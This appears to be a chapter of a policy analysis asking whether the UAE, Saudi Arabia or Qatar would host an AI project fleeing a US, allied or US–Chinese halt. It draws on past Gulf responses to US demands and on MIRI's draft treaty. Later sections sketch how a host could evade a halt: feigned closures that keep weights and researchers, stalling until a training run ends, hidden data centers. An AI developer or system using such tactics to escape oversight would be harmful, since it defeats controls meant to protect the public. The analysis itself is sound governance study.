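The rewards came in stages. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft (2024) announced that the partnership would be backed by a binding agreement on security and legal compliance. Chavez (2025) explains in *U.S. AI Statecraft* that the agreement is a contract between the two companies, negotiated with input from both governments. A joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts.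 In September 2024 the US government approved advanced chips for a site in the UAE that Microsoft would operate. G42 did not get approval to buy Blackwell chips itself until November 2025, almost two years after it broke with China.

The order of events suggests that the Commerce Department's threat did more than Microsoft's investment to persuade G42 to leave China. G42 had agreed to leave before Microsoft invested, and Chavez notes that the Microsoft contract did not require it to remove Huawei equipment or sell its stakes in Chinese companies. But G42 may have acted partly because it expected an American investor to follow, and *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment* (Lim, 2024) reports that a White House adviser, Tarun Chhabra, praised the deal for pushing out Huawei.

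The break was also incomplete. Phenomenal World reports that G42's holdings in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm under Sheikh Tahnoon. The UAE kept working with China on 5G networks, drones and military technology. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* urged American officials to ask what the UAE government was doing about technology companies other than G42. If Washington told Sheikh Tahnoon to remove a fleeing project from G42, he could again comply by moving it to another company he controls.

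### Keeping Blackwell chips away from Huawei equipment

In 2025 the Trump administration asked for less than a full break with China. Zalayat writes that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had to keep their Blackwell systems physically separate from anything that used Huawei technology. In return, the Commerce Department approved the November chip sales to Humain and G42, about six months after President Trump's visit to the region. Qatar has made no publicly known commitment of this kind, and it also uses Huawei equipment.

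The exact terms are secret. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* mentions only "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and Soliman has called on the department to publish the terms. Chavez, writing a month before the approvals, expected the licenses to forbid Chinese technology and staff and to give American officials the right to inspect. The Congressional Research Service cites a report that G42's license has safeguards to stop the chips from benefiting China and Huawei. These accounts agree on the purpose of the condition, but none shows whether anyone has checked that the two companies comply.

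Both states could accept the condition without giving up much, because it didn't affect their other business with China. Zalayat notes that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent still supply data and cloud systems to all three Gulf states, at prices well below those of American rivals. According to Phenomenal World, Aramco has installed models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in its Dammam data centers, and a PIF subsidiary has a $2 billion joint venture with Lenovo to make servers.

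The condition on the UAE did not last long. Just Security notes that after the July 2026 chip rule, G42 can buy chips without the security terms that came with earlier shipments. An Emirati official could reasonably conclude that an American condition is worth accepting even if he dislikes it, because the next US decision may remove it.

### The building site at Khalifa port

COSCO, a Chinese state-owned shipping company, has a large stake in Khalifa port, which is about 80 kilometers from the city of Abu Dhabi and only about 60 kilometers from the American forces at Al Dhafra. CSIS's *Dire Straits* describes a $738 million agreement from 2016 for a COSCO subsidiary to build a container terminal at the port and manage it for 35 years.

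US intelligence agencies came to believe that China was building a secret military facility inside the port. President Biden raised the matter in May and August 2021 with Mohammed bin Zayed, then Abu Dhabi's crown prince and now the UAE's president, who reportedly replied that he had heard Biden "loud and clear". CNN (2021) reported that the work had stopped by November, but its sources warned that the dispute was not over. Middle East Eye's *UAE halts construction at Chinese port project near Abu Dhabi* reports that Anwar Gargash publicly confirmed the halt in December. He insisted that the facilities were not military but said it would be foolish to ignore an ally's concerns.

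The UAE could agree easily because it was protecting a $23 billion purchase of American weapons and gave up very little. It stopped work on one site while the container terminal stayed open, and it never had to admit that the Americans were right.

It may also have made the decision easy to reverse. Leaked US documents reported suspicious construction at the port again in December 2022, including a walled storage site that might already have had water and electricity. If the documents are correct, the halt lasted about a year. But they record what American analysts believed and don't prove that the UAE broke its word. Emirati officials said they had found no evidence of a military facility, and Hussain's *Is US belief that UAE may ‘host PLA base’ an overestimation* cites analysts who think Washington misreads China's role in the region.

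The UAE kept other military ties with China. The two countries held their first joint air exercise in 2023, and Chinese state media reported that the third took place in the UAE in December 2025. In November 2025 Middle East Eye reported a US intelligence assessment that the UAE had hosted Chinese military personnel at one of its bases.

### The F-35s that never came

The arms sale the UAE was protecting included up to 50 F-35 fighters, worth $10.4 billion, along with drones and munitions. The UAE Embassy's *United Arab Emirates Embassy in Washington, DC Statement on Letters of Agreement* (2021) shows that the two governments signed the letters on January 19, 2021, the last full day of President Trump's first term. The Biden administration paused the sale after the signing, so *Dire Straits* must be wrong to date the freeze to Trump's final year.

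American officials wanted the UAE to limit its ties with China, including the use of Huawei equipment in its 5G network. They feared that the network could help China track F-35 jets. In December 2021 the UAE suspended talks on the jets, citing "technical requirements, sovereign operational restrictions, and cost/benefit analysis", according to Ynet's *UAE told the U.S. it will suspend talks on F-35 jets*. "Sovereign operational restrictions" presumably meant American limits on how the UAE could use its own planes.

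The UAE had stopped work at Khalifa port only weeks earlier. Senator Jim Inhofe, who had pressed for this, said he hoped it would help the F-35 sale move forward, but it didn't. A ruler who remembers this episode would have reason to ask for his reward before making a concession.

Abu Dhabi also had other suppliers. That same month it ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France. The Soufan Center's *UAE Balks at F-35 Purchase as Chinese Influence in Gulf Looms Large* (2021) interprets the order as an attempt to make Washington drop its remaining conditions. If so, the attempt failed. Two months after the French order, the UAE bought 12 light-attack training aircraft from China. In September 2024 a senior official said the UAE did not expect to reopen the F-35 talks whoever won the American election, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UAE does not plan to re-open F-35 fighter jet talks with US*.

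This refusal left the UAE without the F-35. The purchase would have made it the first Arab state with the world's most advanced fighter, as the Washington Institute's *Unpacking the UAE F-35 Negotiations* notes. Saudi Arabia may now get the jet first, though Congress must still approve its purchase, according to Defense News' *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026).

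### Russian people and money

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the UAE held a seat on the UN Security Council and abstained on a resolution condemning the attack. The UAE enforces UN sanctions, but Russia can veto those, so there were none over the invasion. The United States and its allies wanted the UAE to stop Russians from using the country to avoid Western sanctions. Instead, Dubai became one of the main places where wealthy Russians moved their families, companies and yachts.

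The Congressional Research Service cites reports that Emirati businesses gained from more trade with Russia and from Russian capital flowing into Dubai's banks and property. Washington was asking Abu Dhabi to take a side, but Gargash said in 2022 that the UAE had "no interest in choosing sides between great powers".

The UAE made its first clear concession 13 months after Russia invaded Ukraine. In February 2023 the United States and Britain sanctioned MTS Bank, a Russian bank with a new branch in Abu Dhabi, and about five weeks later the Emirati central bank withdrew the branch's license. A broader change followed President Biden's order of December 2023, which threatened secondary sanctions against foreign banks that helped finance Russia's military industry. By March 2024, Russian oil companies were waiting weeks or months for payments because banks in the UAE and elsewhere had become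 more cautious.

The government itself changed much less. It did not adopt Western sanctions or expel the Russians who had settled there, and in May 2024 American and allied officials were still pressing it about trade with Russia. It also made itself useful to both Russia and Ukraine, and by August 2025 it had helped them exchange 4,641 prisoners.

This is the closest the record comes to a controlled comparison, because the US changed its method while the state and the subject stayed the same. Two years of requests had little effect on the banks, but a threat to their dollar business changed their behavior within about three months. The UAE's Russian residents could stay, because Washington never made the country choose between them and its banks.

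A team that knew how to build a leading AI model would get far more attention than the Russians in Dubai did, even if its researchers entered the UAE on ordinary visas. Most of those Russians were not doing anything the United States had forbidden, and few American officials cared where they lived.

### The oil cut of October 2022

Of the three states, Saudi Arabia has most plainly refused a US president. Biden visited Jeddah in July 2022, when US fuel prices were high and he wanted the Gulf producers to pump more oil. On October 5, OPEC+, a group of oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia and Russia, cut its production targets by 2 million barrels a day, about 2% of world supply. The Saudi foreign ministry later confirmed that Washington had suggested waiting a month and that the kingdom had declined for economic reasons. A month's delay would have moved the decision past the US midterm elections.

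The kingdom had a strong interest in a high price, because it was exporting roughly 7 million barrels of crude a day and each extra dollar per barrel was worth about $2.6 billion a year. It also had little to fear in the short term, because the United States could not replace Saudi oil and a quarrel that reduced the supply further would have raised American fuel prices again.

Biden promised "consequences", and Senator Bob Menendez, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, called for a freeze on most cooperation, including arms sales. No lasting penalty followed. In November the administration told a US court that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had immunity in a lawsuit over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Saudi Arabia cut production further in 2023. In August 2024 the United States lifted its restrictions on selling offensive weapons to Saudi Arabia, and in 2025 the two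 governments agreed on an arms package worth nearly $142 billion.

The United States was patient partly because the cut did less damage than officials had feared. Several OPEC+ members were already producing below their targets, so actual output fell by much less than 2 million barrels a day, and oil was cheaper at the end of the year than on the day of the decision. A president could let the matter drop, but that would be harder with a fleeing AI project if the harm he feared from it grew each month it kept working.

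### Qatar's guests

Qatar took in both Hamas and the Taliban at American request, so it was not defying Washington when it first hosted them. Its responses to later US requests about these guests are better evidence of how it treats people Washington objects to.

The Taliban office in Doha opened in June 2013 with a flag and a sign that used the name of the group's former government. The Afghan president protested, American officials asked Qatar to act, and the sign and flag came down within days. The office closed in July, but the Taliban's negotiators stayed in the city and signed an agreement there in February 2020 on the withdrawal of US troops.

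In 2014 Qatar took on a more demanding task, promising to keep five senior Taliban prisoners in the country for a year after the United States released them from Guantánamo Bay in exchange for a captured American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl. It then extended their travel ban. In 2018 the five joined the Taliban's political office in Doha, and after the group retook Afghanistan in 2021 they all held senior posts in its government. Qatar kept its promise, but the arrangement only delayed their return to power. If Washington agreed to a similar period of supervised residence for AI researchers, it would have to decide in advance what they could do afterward.

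After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken said in Doha that there could be no more business as usual with the group. But the United States needed Qatar as a channel for negotiating the release of hostages. In November 2024, after Hamas had rejected another proposal, American officials said they had asked Qatar to expel the group. Qatar suspended its mediation, and within about two weeks its foreign ministry said that the negotiators had left Doha but that Hamas's office there had not closed permanently. By January 2025 Qatar was again hosting the talks that produced a ceasefire. Hamas leaders were in Doha when Israel attacked them in September 2025.

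Qatar responded faster than the UAE or Saudi Arabia did in any of their disputes, and its concession was the easiest to undo. It had a strong reason to respond because it depends on the American forces at Al Udeid. But no US administration seems to have insisted on a permanent expulsion, because each one wanted to talk to Qatar's guests sooner or later. If Washington had no use for a fleeing project, Qatar would lose the argument that has let it keep its other guests.

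### What separates the refusals from the concessions

| Dispute | What Washington wanted | Time to a first concession | What the state kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 and Huawei | G42 to leave China | 1–2 years | ByteDance holdings, in a related firm |
| Blackwell chips | Separation from Huawei systems | About 6 months | Chinese equipment elsewhere |
| Khalifa port | An end to construction | Up to 6 months | The terminal, and possibly the site |
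| F-35 sale | Limits on ties with China | None | Huawei's 5G network |
| Russian money | Help with Western sanctions | 13 months | Russian residents and much of the trade |
| Oil cut | A month's delay | None | The whole cut |
| Hamas office | Expulsion | About 2 weeks | The office |

In the two chip cases and the oil cut, these states yielded when they wanted technology that only the United States could supply and resisted when Washington had less to withhold. The F-35 is an exception. The UAE refused the terms even though nobody else could sell it an aircraft of that kind.

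Two further differences help explain that exception. France could supply a fighter good enough for most purposes, whereas China could not supply enough chips for a large AI program. The F-35 conditions would also have required the UAE to give up more, because they affected its national phone network and the freedom of its air force, while G42 had to replace some equipment and sell some shares. How much a demand requires a country to give up seems to matter at least as much as who owns the technology.

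The United States could withhold chips that have no good substitute, so a state hosting a fleeing project would probably give in. But the demand would be to give up the project itself, and a ruler who thought it was close to something extraordinary would see that as a much greater loss than dropping Huawei. Past conduct therefore suggests that all three states would quickly give up a mediocre project, though it is a much weaker guide to what they would do with a brilliant one.

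As the table's last column shows, the state kept something, or may have, in all five disputes where it gave way. A ruler who did the same with a fleeing AI project would switch off the machines, show American officials the empty hall, and quietly keep a few researchers and a copy of the weights. In the earlier cases, what the state kept was usually worth less than what it gave up. With an AI project it could easily be worth more, so Washington would have to follow a public closure with an inspection.

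Delay could also matter more than before. The UAE took up to six months to stop work at Khalifa port after Biden first complained. The first phase of Stargate UAE could complete a large training run in half that time, so a ruler who intended to give in might still stall until the run was over. American officials would presumably expect this and set a deadline of days, which they never did over the port.

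The record of US retaliation would probably encourage a bold ruler. The United States did not freeze a state's assets, withdraw its forces or cut off arms in general in any of the seven disputes. It held back one aircraft, delayed some chips and sanctioned individual companies and banks. But when a threat works, no penalty follows. G42 gave in before BIS had to punish it, so we can't tell from that case whether BIS would have carried out its threat.

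### How much seven disputes can prove

Five of the seven cases involve the UAE, so there is much less evidence about Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Saudi Arabia appears only in the oil cut and the Blackwell condition, and Qatar only as a host. Nobody knows how Saudi Arabia would respond to a demand that it close something already running on its soil. American worries about Huawei, the port and the F-35 were all part of one argument about China, so those three UAE disputes are closer to one long negotiation than to three separate tests.

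The public record is also a poor sample. The port dispute became known because people with access to intelligence talked to reporters, and some of them had reason to present it as an American victory. The understanding between BIS and G42 stayed secret until after the Microsoft deal, and the story about missile technology took three years to come out. Gulf states may have quietly accepted or ignored other demands that nobody has reported, and either kind could change the pattern.

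Most of these demands came from the Biden administration. The current administration has asked for less in some cases and given more, as the July rule shows. A ruler would be unwise to assume that the next president will act like either Biden or the current one.

All seven disputes also began before the war with Iran. The UAE suspended its trade with Iran in August 2026, reportedly at Washington's request. That was a larger sacrifice than any in the table, so Abu Dhabi may be willing to do more to please Washington while the fighting lasts than it was in the older cases.

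The hardest gap to fill in this record is that none of the three rulers has had to give up something he believed could make his country a great power. The UAE walked away from buying the F-35, an advanced fighter, because it could manage without it, and it could replace the Huawei equipment it gave up.

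## How the kind of halt changes the choice

Nearly all the earlier demands came from Washington alone, and the Gulf states could often turn to another government. A halt might come from a president, from a Congress that the president opposes, from American allies, or from the United States and China together. The table gives rough judgments of what a host would face in each case.

| Halt | Who would punish the host | How surely | Who else could help the host |
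|---|---|---|---|
| President's order against one company | The White House | Very likely, until the president drops the order | Chinese chipmakers; other American AI companies |
| Act of Congress, weakly enforced | Congress, and perhaps the next president | Unlikely at first, likelier later | The United States itself, for a while |
| Allies' halt without Washington | Britain and European governments | Fairly likely, but mildly | The United States |
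| US-Chinese agreement | Both powers and most of their partners | Very likely | Almost nobody |

### A president's order against one company

The nearest example is the June 2026 export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. The order did not stop anyone from training new models, so it was not a full halt. The two models were available again after 19 days, on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, although a June executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

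No company could move to Abu Dhabi in 19 days, and few would want to if they expected the order to end that soon. A project would ask for shelter only after months under the order, once it had given up hope of a reversal. Even then, a Gulf ruler might have a less risky way to help. MGX owns part of Anthropic, so Sheikh Tahnoon could lobby the White House to lift an order against Anthropic instead of defying it.

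A host would probably face quick punishment, because the president would have issued the order himself. But he could forgive the host at any time. The host could still buy Chinese chips and keep working with American companies not under the order.

Those companies would also make the project worth little, since they would probably soon overtake it and could then legally sell the ruler a better model. This kind of halt gives the ruler more reason to bargain than to shelter the project, because one man could both grant what the ruler wanted and call off the order.

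### The threatened tax on data centers abroad

Trump's attitude to AI work in the Gulf is unclear. In July his administration loosened chip controls for the UAE, and Arab News took Secretary of State Marco Rubio's tour of the region as clear evidence that the Gulf states were becoming partners in AI infrastructure. On November 20 Trump told reporters, "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries." He immediately added that they could build them but would pay "a tremendous tax" (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them*).

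Mollman's *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (2026) notes that Trump did not specify how the tax would work, which companies would pay it or when it might start. He said he had not yet told his own officials about it. The White House repeated the remarks in its summary of the briefing, but Stan's *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (2026) points out that none of its releases that day set out a policy. Trump's only example was a project in Finland. His stated reason was that China would otherwise "take all of them", according to the Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026).

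The July rule lets eight American companies bring advanced chips into the UAE without a license, but they might now owe a tax for building there. The tax might not apply to Stargate UAE, the largest AI site in the region, because G42 is paying for the buildings. According to MEED, $153 billion of planned data centers in the region face a new risk. *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) suggests instead that uncertain US policy and the turmoil at Nvidia could give the region's own technology companies an advantage.

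The threat could make a ruler either less or more willing to shelter a fleeing project. If Trump objects to legal data centers abroad, he would presumably object much more to a forbidden project. But if the tax drove American companies out of the Gulf anyway, a ruler would have fewer partnerships to lose by sheltering the project, though he would also have fewer new chips to offer it. For now the threat is too vague to change anyone's decision, but it shows how quickly the terms of a partnership with Washington can change.

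### An act of Congress that the president opposes

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again urged a ban, Newsweek reported.

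The bill has not become law. Trump would presumably veto it, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses to override him. But the next Congress will be less friendly to the industry. The Associated Press reports that anger over data centers and electricity prices helped elect many Democrats who had promised to clamp down on them, and it expects tougher rules even if Trump "stalls any federal crackdown".

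Casar wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. This ban would leave most ordinary AI work legal, so the Gulf's American partnerships would continue, and a ruler who sheltered a banned project would risk losing them. But the ban would be harder to enforce abroad, because from outside a data center, AI systems doing research might look much like AI systems serving customers.

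If Congress overrode a veto, the president would still control enforcement. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or have the app banned. The ban took effect in January 2025, but Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it and kept extending the deadline until a sale closed a year later. MGX bought 15% of the new company, so Abu Dhabi knows from experience that a president can treat an act of Congress as negotiable.

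Congress can try to force the president to act by making sanctions mandatory, as it did in 2017 for anyone who made large purchases of Russian weapons. Turkey, a NATO ally, received a Russian air defense system in July 2019, and Washington expelled it from the F-35 program within days. But Trump did not impose the required sanctions until December 2020, 17 months after the delivery. With a delay that long, the first phase of Stargate UAE could finish a training run as large as today's largest.

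The host's suppliers would be more cautious than the host. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their American app stores for almost four weeks after Trump promised not to enforce the ban, and restored it only after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not face penalties. The government generally has five years to seek such penalties, so a company also has to consider what the next president might do. Nvidia, Microsoft and the international banks would probably want similar letters before they dealt with a fleeing project. Without such letters, the host might have trouble buying parts even if it kept its American protection.

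A ruler who admitted a project in early 2027 would have about two years before a new president took office. That may be the best opportunity a host would get under any of the four halts. But weak enforcement also gives the project less reason to leave. A company that expected the White House to ignore the law could stay in California with all its chips, and would need a refuge mainly if its investors or staff feared what the next president might do.

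### A halt by American allies alone

Britain is trying to get governments to agree on limits to AI, though not yet on a halt. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that international principles like these should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

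This outline would not stop a training run, but it gives Saudi Arabia an early choice, because the kingdom is a G20 member and the group works by consensus. Riyadh could support strict wording to look responsible, or quietly weaken the wording to keep its options open. The UAE and Qatar are not members and could take part only as guests.

If Britain, the European Union and Japan later agreed to a real halt and Washington stayed out, the fleeing project would probably be a European one, such as Mistral. European governments could freeze Gulf investments in London and Paris, or delay spare parts for the European fighters that all three Gulf air forces fly. These governments would probably act cautiously, because they want Gulf gas and capital and could not stop the much larger American projects still running. The host would keep its American chips, air defenses and access to dollars.

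In 2025 Abu Dhabi's MGX joined Mistral and Nvidia in planning a 1.4 GW data center campus near Paris. A European halt would hurt that investment and give MGX a reason to invite Mistral's researchers to the Gulf.

But the United States would be a better place for the researchers than the Gulf. It has far more computing power, and no American law would forbid their work. The US government might also want them. Stan reports that Trump said in November that the United States would join a new AI program with Australia, India and Japan only "on a limited basis", adding "We're keeping it in this country". The Gulf would appeal mainly to people who could not get American visas, or who feared another order like June's.

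A Gulf ruler would lose fairly little by defying an allied halt or a weakly enforced act of Congress, but few projects would need him to. The halts that would make projects desperate for shelter are also the hardest for a host to defy.

### An agreement between the United States and China

The United States and China have begun to use similar language about AI. Trump said in November 2026 that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to work on "joint guard rails", but gave no details. In its account of their meeting in Shenzhen, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this agreement was missing from every written statement released after the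 talks.

These statements are a long way from a halt. In the news conference where he described the guardrails, Trump also said, "Whoever wins SI wins" (SI is his term for superintelligence). Still, the two governments are talking. Axios reported that after an earlier summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In November Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

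Trump also said that the United States and China lead in AI and that "there really is no third place". A Gulf monarchy that took in a leading project after both had stopped would be trying to become a third AI power. An agreement that bound only the United States and China would not forbid this. But China might suspect the United States of using the project to cheat, since it would be staffed by Americans and run on American chips beside an American air base. The United States would then have to close the project to save the agreement, and would probably press its Gulf partner harder than it would if it had halted alone.

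### What the MIRI draft would ask of members

The most detailed public proposal for a joint halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted 15 articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. A real agreement would probably be milder, but the draft is useful because it explicitly deals with countries that refuse to join.

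Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. These limits are very low. The 11,000 chips Humain would have for itself under its Nvidia program could pass the higher limit in about 25 hours and the lower one in about two and a half hours. Falcon 180B, which Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released in 2023, took nearly 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the UAE would have to give up training models it could already build three years ago.

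Within 120 days, members would also have to declare every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and put it under monitoring. About seven GB300s would exceed that limit, so the rule would cover practically every serious AI computer in the Gulf.

The draft treats non-members much more harshly. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make chips, and would need permission to sell them even ordinary advanced processors. A non-member could still rent computers in a member country, under monitoring, but Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end such rentals too.

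Researchers would face similar controls. Members could not fund, host, teach or supervise prohibited research, so even the lightest grade of shelter would break the agreement if the team continued its work. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had done such research and might track where they worked. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because the leading companies employ only around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Members would also offer asylum to anyone who reported a violation, so an engineer in Riyadh could expose a secret project and leave safely.

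If a state went ahead anyway, members would normally begin with trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans, or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb the data center. This would apply whether the state was a member, a non-member or a former member. The other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack of this kind.

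That promise would worry a Gulf ruler more than any sanction. The United States would have agreed in advance not to punish China for a justified strike on his territory, and might carry out the strike itself. Trump's order on defending Qatar would offer little protection against an attack Washington had already accepted as legitimate.

### Whether Gulf states would join

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition that included both powers to attract nearly all other states. The two powers would offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would sanction states that still refused to join. The Gulf states have an unusually strong reason to join. Under the draft, only members could own AI chips, so a state that stayed out would risk all the money it had spent on data centers. A member could keep running existing models for paying customers, which is what most Gulf data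 centers will do anyway.

All three states have also joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1988 American officials discovered that Saudi Arabia had secretly bought ballistic missiles from China, of a type designed to carry nuclear warheads. Riyadh joined the treaty later that year to reassure Washington, but kept the missiles. A Gulf state might likewise sign an AI agreement to keep its chips without cooperating fully.

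The rulers would have good reason to complain, because they would be admitting American and Chinese inspectors to their data centers and giving up much of what they mean by sovereign AI. They would also have little say, since the governing council in the MIRI draft begins with only the United States and China, and each can block any decision. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a variant of the same text, would create a council of 15 with ten elected seats, one of which a Gulf state could sometimes hold. A ruler who regretted joining could leave after a year's notice, but he would first have to surrender or destroy his larger groups of chips.

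He might ask for something in return. Scher and colleagues mention, as an option outside their draft, that the great powers could move key AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if one power withdrew. They name no countries. The Gulf has cheap power, half-finished sites and working relations with both Washington and Beijing, so its rulers could reasonably apply to host it. The main drawbacks are that Iran can strike these sites, and that either power might doubt whether a Gulf government would hand over or destroy the chips when asked.

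A state could also delay signing to get better terms, as Saudi Arabia did in its nuclear talks with Washington. A project looking for refuge would find that period attractive. But if the coalition applied its chip ban to states that had not yet signed, the host would lose access to new chips from the first day of the delay.

### The only host left

The main objection to expecting shelter under a joint halt is that the Gulf states could no longer hedge between the US and China. In Arab News' *Oil to algorithms*, Sam Winter-Levy said they could put pressure on Washington by freezing payments, turning back to Chinese providers, or even trying to seize American chips on their soil. A joint halt would remove the Chinese providers. Freezing payments would matter less to companies that had already stopped building new systems. A ruler could still seize the chips but would have no supplier to replace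 them.

However, a joint halt also makes the project far more valuable. If every other leading developer has stopped, the project will have no competition, and its host might gain an advantage it could not buy with oil money. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a US halt alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They estimated that a US-Chinese halt without global enforcement would also fail, probably within a couple of years, because a developer elsewhere would catch up. A ruler might hope that developer would be in his country.

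The earlier rule, that shelter is worthwhile when qV − rL > B, shows how much more valuable the project would have to be under a joint halt. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a joint halt cuts the chance of useful work (q) to 5%, raises the chance of retaliation (r) to 95%, and doubles the loss from retaliation (L) to 200. If the gain from refusing or trading (B) is still 10, the project's value (V) must exceed (10 + 190) / 0.05, or 4,000. That is nearly nine times what the pessimistic ruler required under an American halt. If q were 20% instead, V would have to exceed only 1,000.

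The reply therefore depends mostly on whether the project could run at all, which might become easier with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI falls by a factor of three each year. A run of 2 × 10²⁷ operations would take 11,000 chips almost six years today. After three years at that rate, the same result would need about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, which those chips could finish in 11 weeks. That is optimistic for the project, because much of the progress has come from thousands of researchers whose work the halt would forbid. A small team in hiding would make slower progress, but it might need only a building that inspectors had overlooked.

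For the next few years, though, the objection is stronger than the reply. The chips in the Gulf are few, their locations are mostly known, and two great powers would be looking for them. The agreement might also change what a ruler thought of the project. He could dismiss an order against one company as politics, and a European halt as timidity. But if the United States and China each gave up the chance to beat the other, he would have to consider that they might be right about the danger, and that the project could do him more harm than good.
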